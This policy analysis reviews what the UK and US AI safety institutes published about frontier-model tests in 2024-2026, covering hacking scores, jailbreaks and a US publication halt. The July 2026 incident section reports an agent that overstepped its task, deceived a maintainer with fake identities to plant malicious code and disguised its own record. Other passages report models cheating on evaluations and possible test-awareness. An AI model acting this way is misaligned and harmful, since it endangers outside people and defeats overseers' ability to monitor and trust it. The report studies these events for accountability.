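| Versions | One version from before the release | How earlier versions behaved and what changed afterwards |
| Safeguards | Whether certain attacks worked (Claude only) | How the filters work, how often they fail and which weaknesses remain |
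| Internal use | Nothing | What the model did when staff used it, including incidents |
| Decisions | Nothing | Staff doubts, and why managers went ahead despite them |

Some of this information could change how testers interpret their results. Suppose a model fails a set of biology questions. The score alone doesn't show whether the model lacks the knowledge or the testers' methods failed to draw it out. If the testers know that the developer removed most of the relevant material from the training data, they can conclude that the model probably lacks the knowledge. If they know that the developer's own team got much better answers from the same model, they should suspect their methods.

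The problem is similar when a model behaves well. Charnock and colleagues mention that Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, measured low rates of deception in Claude Sonnet 4.5 but was concerned that the model might have recognised that it was being tested. The developer's full records could help settle such a question.

Sometimes a developer shares only a summary. OpenAI told METR, a nonprofit evaluator, that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. Such a statement is more useful than silence, since a false one would expose the company if the truth came out, but METR had to take it on trust.

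Internal use is the largest gap. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, argue that testing a model in isolation is not enough, because risk also comes from how a company runs and governs it, and a model can cause harm without ever reaching customers. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's model is an example of such harm. A test might have shown beforehand that the model could break into a network, but it could not have revealed the attack itself.

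Brundage and colleagues propose that outside auditors should see training processes and governance records and interview staff. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest of their four levels of assurance, and they say the top two levels are not yet feasible. Several of them work for organisations that evaluate AI systems and would gain from more demand for audits, but they do not exaggerate what evaluators can do now.

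They also argue that publication alone would not be enough, since some details are rightly confidential and most readers could not interpret them. Like the Seoul clause, this argument supports telling an expert body more than the public. They still want auditors to publish at least a summary of their conclusions.

According to the Frontier Model Forum (2025), the developers' own association, a company's internal teams carry out the risk assessment, and third parties can complement it. If companies see the division of work this way, an institute does not learn what the internal teams know just by testing a model. A developer could share that knowledge separately, and some of the agreements provide for sharing information as well as models. But a system card's statement that an institute tested the model is not evidence that the developer also told the institute what it knew.

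### What the institutes declined to certify

In both reports, US AISI and UK AISI warn readers not to treat the results as an indication of whether a model is "safe or appropriate for release". They describe their findings as preliminary and as a partial assessment at one point in time. An updated version of either model might produce different results. The comparisons with other models are not endorsements, and estimating how likely or severe a harm is would require considering factors that the tests did not cover.

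US AISI and UK AISI attach a similar warning to their unfavorable findings about Claude. A developer can use other measures against misuse besides the safeguards the institutes tested, so a successful jailbreak does not by itself show how dangerous the product is. They also note that companies and countries disagree about which requests a model should refuse.

These warnings follow from the limits on time, money and access that the testers describe elsewhere in the reports, so they are more than legal caution. A developer that presented such a test as official clearance would be claiming something the institutes had expressly refused to say. Anthropic and OpenAI kept the decision to release, and both had made it before the public could read the warnings.

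## What has the UK institute made public since 2025?

After the o1 report of December 2024, the UK institute published no post on its website dedicated to tests of a particular model for eleven months. It resumed in November 2025 with three Anthropic models, and in 2026 it published results for at least nine other named models. Most of the newer reports cover one subject, usually hacking, while the 2024 reports covered three or four.

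### Major releases and the public record of their tests

The institute publishes under the name AISI, and the list of posts on its website is the best guide to what it has released. The table shows the posts listed up to 26 October 2026 alongside major model releases since January 2025, and adds a test from December 2026. A dash means that the institute's posts and the press coverage don't settle the point. Where there is a dash in the system card column, the card may still address it.

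| Model (developer) | Release | UK test before release | Institute's own publication | Institute's tests in the system card | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 (Meta) | April 2025 | — | Nothing by name | — | No trace by name |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | — | Nothing by name | — | No trace by name |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | — | Nothing by name | — | No trace by name |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (Anthropic) | August 2025 | — | Alignment tests, 26 November 2025 | — | Published by name |
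| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | September 2025 | Yes | Alignment tests, 26 November 2025 | — | Published by name |
| Gemini 3 (Google DeepMind) | November 2025 | Presupposed in Parliament | Nothing by name | — | Mentioned without results |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | 24 November 2025 | Yes | Alignment tests, 26 November 2025 | — | Published by name |
| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | 7 April 2026, limited | — | Hacking tests, April and May 2026 | Section on external testing | Published by name |
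| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | April 2026 | — | Hacking tests, 30 April 2026 | — | Published by name |
| Claude Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | June 2026 | Probably | Comparison, July; incident, August and October 2026 | Several vulnerabilities | By name; safeguard flaws by developer only |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | June 2026 | Probably | Nothing by name | Several vulnerabilities | Developer only |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | Mid-2026 | Probably | Comparison, July; incident, August 2026 | Several vulnerabilities | By name; safeguard flaws by developer only |
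| GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4-Pro, Kimi K3 (Chinese developers) | 2026 | — | Comparisons, July 2026 | — | Published by name |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 3 September 2026 | — | Simulated attacks, 28 September; network test, December 2026 | — | Published by name |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | September 2026, restricted | — | Nothing by name | — | No trace by name |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 (Anthropic) | 2026 | Reportedly not | Nothing by name | — | No trace by name |
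| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | November 2026 | — | Network test, December 2026 | — | Published by name |

The entries on vulnerabilities are based on Transformer's comparison of OpenAI's and Anthropic's system cards. Developers normally publish a card with the model, so findings in a card suggest that testing took place before release.

Whether AISI publishes a result itself varies more by finding than by model. It published how well Mythos 5 did in a simulated attack, but the public learned about the weak points in the model's safeguards from Anthropic. Anthropic's card is the only known public account of what AISI found about Fable 5.

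The table cannot show a fifth possibility, that AISI published a model's results without naming the model. In December 2025 it released pooled results from more than 30 unnamed systems. These could include Llama 4, Grok 4 and GPT-5, which may therefore appear as unnamed dots on a chart.

No title or summary on AISI's list names a model made by Google, Meta or xAI, although Google DeepMind has publicly confirmed that it works with the institute on testing. Nearly all the named unflattering results concern Anthropic and OpenAI, the two companies whose work with the institute is best documented. The posts give no evidence on whether the other companies' models are more or less safe, so reading them as a ranking would favor those companies without justification.

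None of the named reports is known to have appeared before the release of the model it covers. AISI tested a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 and published its report two days after the launch. Its report on GPT-6 Astra came 25 days after that model's release. It is unclear whether the GPT-5.5 report came before or after the release. Mythos Preview is a special case because Anthropic announced it but kept it from general sale. AISI published its results for that model after the announcement but before most people could have used it.

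### The Frontier AI Trends Report

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published on 18 December 2025, combines two years of tests on language models released between 2022 and October 2025. In most tests, each model attempted each task ten times. The charts show the best score achieved up to each date. AISI left out the names of models and companies because it wanted to show trends rather than compare products.

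The best models completed half of the apprentice-level hacking tasks on average, up from just over 10% in early 2024. In 2025, for the first time, a model completed tasks that normally require a person with more than ten years' experience. AISI also measured the longest hacking tasks that models could complete at least half the time, based on how long a human expert would need. That length doubled roughly every eight months.

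The biology results were more detailed than those in the 2024 reports, which omitted the UK institute's own findings in this area. Models' advice on laboratory problems scored almost 90% higher than human experts' advice. In another study, people without scientific training wrote instructions for a laboratory procedure, using either a frontier model or only the internet. The odds of writing workable instructions were 4.7 times higher for those with the model (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9).

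In every system they examined, AISI's testers had found a universal jailbreak, a single technique that works across many kinds of harmful request. Finding one took an expert ten minutes for one model and more than seven hours for another released six months later. AISI attributed such differences mainly to how much work the company had put into its defences, and found that more capable models were not reliably better protected.

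That finding would help a hospital choose between two products if the hospital knew which one had lasted ten minutes. Many of the report's charts plot scores by release date, so an informed reader might guess some of the models' identities but could not confirm them.

The report also covers abilities a model would need to escape human control. On 11 tests of skills involved in self-replication, such as obtaining computing power, the success rate rose from under 5% in 2023 to over 60% in two models by the summer of 2025. AISI stressed that the tasks were simplified and that it had seen no model try to copy itself spontaneously.

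As in 2024, the institute thought it might be underestimating what models could do at their best. It often could not train them further on its own data, and it did not always build software suited to the task.

### What the institute says about publishing

AISI's blog post *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, which accompanied the report, is the closest thing to a publication policy. AISI wrote that it had until then "primarily shared" its results "within government channels and with AI companies". It said it was publishing because AI was advancing so fast that the public needed evidence too, and that it planned regular editions. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) gives transparency and public trust as the reasons for the report. It also says that findings go to AI companies, national security partners and other countries as part of day-to-day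 work.

The following month, the responsible minister told Parliament that the institute aims to publish results where commercial and security sensitivities allow. The Trends Report adds a firm rule that the institute withholds its methods for high-risk tests to prevent their misuse.

AISI does not appear to have published any rule on which results it will release, how soon, or what happens if a developer objects. It did not say how often its "regular" Trends Reports would appear, and ten months after the first one, its list of posts did not include a second.

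AISI took at least six months to publish one set of test results. In December 2025, the Trends Report used outside data to estimate that freely downloadable models were four to eight months behind the leading closed ones. In July 2026, AISI disclosed that its own hacking tests in 2025 had found a gap of six to ten months. The institute may have wanted to check its figures first, and nothing suggests that a company asked it to wait. But legislators who read the Trends Report had a less specific estimate than the government's own testers had produced.

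Within a few months of releasing a report that named no models, AISI was publishing scores for individual models. It did not explain why it had changed its approach or whether developers had to agree to publication.

### Hacking tests with names attached

For the named reports of 2026, AISI relied on the separate hacking challenges also used in the 2024 reports and on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks where the model has to carry out an attack from beginning to end. The range AISI used most, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a human professional about 20 hours.

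Anthropic had described Mythos Preview as too dangerous for general release. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (2026), AISI judged it a step up from earlier models. It solved 73% of expert-level challenges and was the first model to complete The Last Ones, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, according to BeInCrypto's *Claude Mythos Cracks 73% of Expert Cyber Tasks*.

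AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own once it had a way in. The range had no defenders who might notice an intruder, so the test could not show how the model would do against a well-guarded company.

Within the month, AISI published similar tests of GPT-5.5. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* describes it as the second model to complete one of the simulated attacks. Digital Today reported that it averaged 71.4% on the hardest challenges, compared with 68.6% for Mythos Preview. The 73% given earlier for Mythos Preview probably comes from a different set of tasks. GPT-5.5 took under 11 minutes to solve one problem that AISI thought would take an expert about 12 hours.

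A developer can gain from making its model sound either formidable or safe, and these two reports let outsiders check such claims. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* describes sceptics who suspected Anthropic of exaggerating the danger of Mythos Preview, partly because GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of hacking tests and no catastrophe had followed GPT-5.5's launch. Because AISI had published scores for both models, people could see that Mythos Preview was unusually capable and that a competitor had an equally capable model within weeks.

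In May AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). No model had completed Cooling Tower before. AISI had already shortened the Trends Report's eight-month doubling time to 4.7 months in February, and the newest models exceeded that trend too, although The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* notes that this might be a single jump.

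The July comparison extended the tests to models whose weights anyone can download. GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well in hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* puts the cost of one long run on a cyber range at about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. These may be the summer's most important figures for defenders, because nobody can withdraw a downloaded model or repair its safeguards.

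In the same month, AISI and the American institute published a joint assessment of a third such model, Kimi K3. The institutes found that it was less capable at hacking than the leading American closed models.

Two posts from the summer show that these published scores can be too high or too low. In one, AISI reported that it had found models cheating in every one of its hacking evaluations, so a model can solve a task without having the skill the task was meant to measure. In the other, it showed that models achieve more when testers let them use more computing power, so a score can also understate what a model can do.

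### The incident of July 2026

On 28 July 2026, AISI's security staff noticed data leaving a test system through an anonymity network. An AI agent in a hacking test had been acting against real people on the open internet. AISI published an account in its *Incident Report*, which Cyber Daily dates to 4 August.

The test compared an older range with a new one. AISI ran seven models on them, 122 times in all. Its staff had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the filters that developers use to block hacking. In 10 runs, agents took 19 actions outside the task. GPT-5.6 Sol took two of these, both in one of its 35 runs. Mythos 5 took the other 17, so it accounted for the other 9 runs, about one in five of its 43. The other five models took no such actions in their 44 runs.

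In the most serious case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused to accept the code. The agent also sent files and messages to real people, some of which contained harmful code.

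The one-in-five figure does not reliably indicate how often Mythos 5 would do such things elsewhere. The runs influenced each other, because one agent left public messages offering to cooperate with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind. In some runs, a faulty instruction made the agent believe that the task had no permitted solution. But agents also went outside the task in runs where they had everything they needed to solve it properly.

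AISI accepted much of the blame. It had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, had no real-time monitoring of the test, and had not reconsidered the risk of internet access as models improved. The behaviour went unnoticed from 25 to 28 July, though staff stopped all the runs within about an hour of noticing it. AISI found no resulting harm, but acknowledged that in several cases only an alert person had prevented it.

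The institute told the software platform GitHub and other affected parties. It also published a technical report, which is 35 pages long according to Pinsent Masons, and planned an outside review by METR. Anthropic said it would examine the records of Mythos 5's behaviour too. In October AISI published one post on its security changes and another on why the model had acted as it did.

The institute deserves credit for this openness, and it published faster than it usually does after an ordinary test. But it was also under pressure to publish, because the mistakes were partly its own, outsiders had already seen the agent's activity on a public platform, and the people affected needed an explanation. AISI faces none of that pressure when it privately finds a flaw in an unreleased model.

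The incident also gives a reason to question whether the institute is a safe place to send information about risks. Because testers run models with the filters off, a model can cause harm from the testers' own computers. Ollie Whitehouse, a senior official at the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's authority on computer security, warned that detecting such behaviour afterwards would not be enough (Muncaster, 2026, *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*). If AISI had kept the incident to itself, nobody outside could have judged whether its precautions were adequate.

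### Two accounts of GPT-6 Astra

In September AISI looked for the same behaviour in OpenAI's models, this time in simulations. It found that GPT-6 Astra engaged in unauthorised supply-chain attacks more often than OpenAI's earlier models had. Such attacks plant malicious code in software that other people rely on, as the Mythos 5 agent had tried to do.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) had given a seemingly opposite account on 3 September. It reported that the model was better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and kept more reliably to security limits and its permissions. When OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 tasks from its own staff's use of Codex, its coding agent, Astra drew about half as many warnings for serious misbehaviour.

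Both results can be right, because a model can misbehave less often overall and still do one particular thing more often. OpenAI counted serious misbehaviour of any kind across its staff's coding tasks, while AISI looked for one kind of attack in its own simulations. On 9 September OpenAI added a caution to the card that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

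The public nevertheless had a more accurate picture after 28 September. A company planning to let Astra work on shared software could see that the general improvement OpenAI described might not cover this danger. This is the clearest recent case of an institute adding a check to what a developer published, and it worked because both had published.

It came 25 days after the model's public release. Gooding had already written in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, an article on the launch for the security company Socket, that independent tests had revealed violations of the model's permitted scope.

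### Zero Energy

AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with modern defences, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it. In December of that year, GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports both the prediction and the result.

Unlike earlier ranges, Zero Energy contained no weaknesses planted for a model to find. Its network had separate sections for office work, administration and research, and the model had to obtain a stored form of an administrator's password for the research section. AISI told the model the goal and gave no hints.

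| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | — | — |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range*. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that an unrelated technical fault cut short a twelfth attempt by GPT-6 Astra.

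AISI weakened the test by misconfiguring a router, which let the models reach protected parts of the network from the start, though without login details. They therefore began roughly where an intruder would be after an initial break-in, so the results do not show that they could have broken in themselves. The network had automatic defences but no security team, cloud services or real users. AISI also turned off one Windows protection because it did not work well in the simulation.

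However, AISI thought that a larger budget, better supporting software or human guidance could have improved the results. It also ran these tests with the internet off because of what it had learned in July.

The institute took the outcome as support for OpenAI's own judgment that both models had reached its "Critical" level for hacking, according to cursdeguvernare.ro's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*, a Romanian news report. Support from an independent tester is useful, but OpenAI had already announced the rating for GPT-6 Astra at its release three months earlier. The newer model was also already public. According to UNIAN's *GPT-6.2 Astra від OpenAI розв'язала найскладнішу кіберзадачу за п'ять годин і $50*, a Ukrainian account based on The Guardian's reporting, OpenAI said the public version had come out two weeks before, with stricter limits on hacking than the version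 AISI tested.

### What different readers can learn

Network defenders benefit most from this record because they can act on a trend without knowing which product is behind it. After the Mythos Preview test, AISI advised them to install updates regularly, restrict access and keep thorough logs, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*. After Zero Energy, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, advised organisations to fix vulnerabilities within hours and to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. He expected freely available models to match Astra's hacking ability during 2027.

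Haigh acknowledged that the measures were not new, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Defenders learned from the tests how soon they would need them. A hospital's security team could use the Zero Energy report to argue for funding now without the details of any attack.

The same team would still lack the finding from the opening hospital example, which was about one particular model's safeguards. AISI's reports on named models mostly cover what a model can do with its filters off. Press accounts of the GPT-5.5 report mention an assessment of safeguards, but otherwise the public has learned of weak safeguards either from the Trends Report, which doesn't name the models, or from the developers, who choose what to put in their cards.

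An ordinary user who reads everything AISI has published will learn that experts have broken the safeguards of every system they tested, and that some systems are far easier to break than others, but not which ones to avoid. The Trends Report's survey of 2,028 people in Britain found that a third had used AI for emotional support or company in the past year, but it does not compare the chatbots they used.

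Legislators can follow the general trend quite well. They can see that AISI's forecasts were repeatedly too low, that downloadable models are catching up, and that a government laboratory with strong staff lost control of a test. Any of these could justify a hearing or a larger budget.

Outsiders can't tell how much AISI has left unpublished. *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025), written by its director at the time, reports that AISI had tested more than 30 models by the end of 2025. By then, it had published posts dedicated to its tests of five named models, counting the two from 2024. The other tests may have found nothing alarming, or AISI may have told the developers about serious problems that they then fixed or ignored. A member of Parliament can ask a minister which happened, but the government has already declined to say even which models the institute has received.

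## Why did the US institute stop publishing its assessments?

In June 2026, White House officials reportedly told the US institute to stop publishing its assessments of AI models while they carried out a new executive order. The government has not publicly explained the instruction. By then the institute had gone almost eighteen months without publishing an assessment of an American model, so the instruction cannot fully explain why publication stopped.

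### What the institute had published

When it announced the May 2026 agreements, NIST said the institute had completed more than 40 evaluations. NIST's list of the institute's announcements and its pages on individual models show five published assessments up to that date and two more in July.

| Published | Model | Country | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | US | Public jailbreaks usually got past its safeguards |
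| December 2024 | o1 (OpenAI) | US | Better than earlier models at public hacking challenges |
| September 2025 | Three DeepSeek models | China | Behind US models in performance, cost, security and adoption |
| December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking (Moonshot AI) | China | Best Chinese model so far, but behind leading US models |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | China | About eight months behind leading US models |
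| 17 July 2026 | GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | China | Probably the best downloadable model at its release, but behind leading US models |
| 23 July 2026 | Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | China | Well behind the best US models at hacking |

Some accounts of the halt overstate how much the institute had published. The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026) credits it with "a public track record of more than forty evaluations", which would mean that the halt ended a steady flow of reports. The share of evaluations that were published is hard to calculate, because NIST did not define an evaluation and the September 2025 report covers three models. But even if each model counts as a separate evaluation, only seven had been published by May 2026, or fewer than one in five.

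The assessments of both American models date from the joint tests of 2024, and every assessment since then has been of a Chinese model. This is partly because the Trump administration, in its 2025 AI Action Plan, told the institute to study Chinese models and publish evaluations "as appropriate" of how closely they follow the Chinese Communist Party's talking points. In December 2025, CAISI reported that Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of those talking points when asked in Chinese and 7% in English. No similar public instruction covers American models.

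Another, practical reason is that the institute depends on voluntary agreements to test unreleased American models. It could run the DeepSeek models and GLM-5.2 on its own cloud servers without asking the developers, because anyone can download them. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for legislators, states that the earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic did not provide for public transparency about testing. The briefing quotes only NIST's announcement, so the unpublished terms may differ, but the publication record since 2024 gives no reason to think they do.

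The later reports do include American models, as comparisons. The 2025 DeepSeek report used four, including OpenAI's GPT-5 series and Anthropic's Opus 4, according to Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek*. A buyer can use such scores to see how far a Chinese product lags behind American ones. The scores are less useful to a hospital choosing between two American products, because the institute picks the tests to examine the Chinese model.

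### A dismissed director and a contested order

In April 2026 Collin Burns, an AI researcher who had worked at Anthropic, became the institute's director. The administration removed him after four days, and Chris Fall took over. Representative Ro Khanna later wrote that many people attributed the removal to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. Khanna was only reporting what people believed, but the government did have a dispute with the company. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* reports that the government had declared Anthropic a supply chain risk earlier that year, after it refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose".

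White House officials disagreed about Anthropic's Mythos model, announced the same month. According to Tech Policy Press, Chief of Staff Susie Wiles, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross saw it as a national security emergency. David Sacks, an investor who had been Trump's chief adviser on AI, saw it as a competitive asset that needed protection from regulation.

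A draft executive order would have given the National Security Agency, the Treasury and other agencies 90 days to test new models. CyberScoop reported that Trump postponed it hours before its signing was due to be announced. Sacks then got the period cut to 30 days and kept participation voluntary, according to a single unnamed source in Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026). Trump signed the revised version, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June.

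### Who may share results under the order

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), published in the Federal Register, directs the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to create a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at hacking. They must also set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". A developer can then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days.

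In the text, the 30 days of government access come before the developer releases the model to "other trusted partners", although press accounts usually describe this as access before public release. The developer and the government select these partners together, and the Congressional Research Service takes them to include companies that run critical infrastructure. If the public gets the model later still, the government may have had it for well over a month by then, and a group of favored companies may also have it already.

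The order requires the departments to carry out this process while "sharing such assessments with AI developers and researchers as appropriate". It neither mentions nor forbids sharing results with the public.

It is also unclear who decides what is appropriate. Under the next sentence, the director of the NSA makes "such a determination" after consulting other officials. Senator Ted Budd read this as the power to decide when to share results. But the preceding sentence uses "determine" for setting the threshold, so the director's power more naturally covers deciding which models count as covered frontier models. If Budd is right, the head of an intelligence agency controls who sees the results; otherwise, the departments share that responsibility and no single official has to answer for a refusal.

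The order also protects developers, with "nondisclosure requirements" for their models and safeguards for confidentiality and intellectual property. It does not specify whom the nondisclosure requirements bind, but they would give developers little protection unless they bound the government's evaluators. A company could therefore make secrecy a condition of access to its models.

The order does not mention the American institute. Axios noted that it gave the institute no role, although the institute had been testing models since the Biden administration. The three lead departments must consult the Commerce Secretary, but only through the director of NIST. The order does not require the institute to stop publishing, so that instruction must have been a separate decision.

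The order gives hospitals some protection even without publication. It creates a clearinghouse to find software vulnerabilities and distribute repairs, and it directs officials to help operators such as rural hospitals get defensive tools. A hospital could receive a repair for its software without learning which model had exposed the flaw. But in the opening example, the model complied with one in five disguised requests, and repairing the hospital's software would not change that. The hospital would need to know about this finding when deciding how quickly to strengthen its defences or whether to buy the model.

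### The instruction to stop

The Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported on 9 June that administration officials had told the institute to pause public reports on its model reviews while the order took effect. According to Gizmodo's summary, Cairncross was one of the officials who gave the instruction. The institute was to continue testing models and working with other agencies.

A White House spokeswoman, Liz Huston, did not confirm or deny the report. She told the Journal that carrying out Trump's AI agenda was "a whole-of-government effort" involving many agencies.

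No text of the instruction is public. Later letters from members of Congress cite press reports, including the Journal's, and add no direct evidence. The absence of new reports on American models after 9 June doesn't confirm the story either, since there had been none since December 2024. The instruction may still have stopped reports already in preparation, or prevented the institute from publishing such reports again as it did in 2024.

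According to the Journal, the instruction came amid growing concern that criminals could use advanced models, including Mythos, for cyberattacks or biological weapons. Anthropic had first given Mythos only to selected organisations and was releasing a public version with more safeguards that week. Officials had just started to build a classified testing process and had to decide which results belonged in it. A short pause was reasonable on these grounds, because officials could not take back a report once they had published it.

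The security argument is less convincing for a long halt to all reports on American models. The British institute had published Mythos Preview's hacking scores in April and May without describing how to repeat the attacks. Officials might answer that American tests draw on classified knowledge that the British ones lack, but the American institute's mandate, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, is to lead "unclassified evaluations" of abilities that could threaten national security. Officials would still have to review unclassified results before publication, because they may contain a company's secrets or a dangerous detail. That is a reason to edit or delay a report, and to withhold it for some findings.

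Rivalry between offices is another possible motive. People familiar with the matter told the Journal that some officials thought the order gave a new group work that the institute was already doing. The newspaper described the order as a victory for Bessent and Cairncross. Rivalry is compatible with the security explanation, since an official who fears cyberattacks may also want his own office to control the response.

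### Why assessments of Chinese models continued

The institute published its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 17 July, less than six weeks after the reported instruction. Six days later it published the assessment of Kimi K3 with the British institute. The halt was therefore only partial, although AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* said in November that the institute had stopped publishing its research.

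The models' Chinese origin explains the publication of the Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 reports better than British involvement does. British involvement might explain the Kimi K3 report, since the British institute could have published the findings anyway, but the Americans produced the GLM-5.2 report alone. The order's system of voluntary access is aimed at developers that work with the US government, while the Action Plan had specifically called for publications on Chinese models. Publishing the reports also carried little risk of breaking an agreement with an American company. Officials have not confirmed that they made an exception, so they may instead have relaxed the pause, or it may never have covered these reports.

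UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) is a good example of how quick publication can help defenders. It came out a week after Moonshot AI released the model and four days before the date by which the company planned to let anyone download it. Defenders could therefore read it while the model's safeguards were still under the company's control. In the simulated company network also used in the British tests, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 attack steps, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. It completed the entire attack in one of ten attempts. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

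The two institutes called the results preliminary. They could run only some of their tests because of how Moonshot AI hosted Kimi K3, and they estimated the model's overall hacking ability from a single set of 41 tasks.

The GLM-5.2 report also weakens the argument that publishing any American result was too dangerous. A month after the reported halt, the institute published a hacking score for Mythos Preview, the model that had prompted much of the concern. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) compares the Chinese model with Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 at turning known flaws in the Chrome browser into working attacks. Each model earned points for reaching stages of an attack. Mythos Preview earned 57% of the available points, GPT-5.5 41%, Opus 4.8 38% and GLM-5.2 21%. The testers had switched off the American models' system-level safeguards, such as external filters, to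 measure their full abilities.

Like the British institute, it did so without explaining how to carry out the attacks. If officials judged those scores safe to release as a comparison, they could probably have released a similar report about Mythos Preview itself. Some other results might have been too sensitive to release, and only the officials know what the unpublished tests found.

Both July reports also left out the test of Communist Party talking points that had appeared in the Kimi K2 Thinking report. The omission went against the Action Plan, and it would be odd if the institute simply wanted to publish whatever embarrassed China. It is not known whether the institute stopped running the test or stopped publishing the results.

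### Questions from Congress

Budd, a Republican senator, wrote to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, on 26 June. In the letter, published by Senator Budd's office (2026), he accepted the administration's security aims and praised the NSA's expertise. He asked the two officials to let the institute keep working alongside other agencies and to allow publication "to the extent possible".

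He stressed research and competition more than consumer protection. He wrote that open findings help other researchers build better tests, and that the reports on DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese products. He did not ask for any particular report. His request would have let officials keep sensitive results secret, but it would have required them to judge each report instead of withholding them all.

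Fall resigned in July, about three months after taking over, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting director of the institute. Fall was the second leader to leave the institute that year, and the resignation came within weeks of the institute being barred from publishing much of its work. There is no public evidence that the halt caused the resignation.

Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on 13 August (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). He describes Fall's departure as a resignation but later cites public reports that the White House had forced him out. Khanna asked Lutnick to justify the removal of both directors, the deletion of the web page on the May agreements and the block on publishing model assessments. He also asked whether the institute would test future Chinese models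 for propaganda and disinformation, and how the department would deal with dangerous downloadable models while the institute had no permanent director.

Khanna set a deadline of 1 September, but no reply to him or to Budd appears to be public. The AP dates Congress's questions to August, which overlooks Budd's letter. The two letters came from different parties, which suggests that concern about the halt was not limited to Democrats. Neither man could compel an answer by letter. Both based their case for publication largely on competition with China, and neither mentioned an American hospital's need to know about an American model.

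### A framework the public cannot read

The departments had until 1 August to design the voluntary framework. On 3 August a White House official announced that they had met the deadline. According to The Next Web, the White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. The benchmarks and the threshold for covered models were classified.

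The White House had no plans to publish the framework, but The Next Web reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. Fortune (2026) reported that Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller companies met officials in Washington the following day to discuss it. Fortune described that version as the current draft, so the framework may have been less finished than the White House claimed.

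Classifying the benchmarks is easier to defend than hiding the framework's rules. If the exact tests were known, developers could train models to pass them and attackers could look for methods that the tests miss. But the government could disclose which kinds of risk it checks, how many companies take part and whether officials may publish a summary afterwards without revealing the test questions. Keeping those terms secret prevents outsiders from judging whether the framework adds to public knowledge or replaces it.

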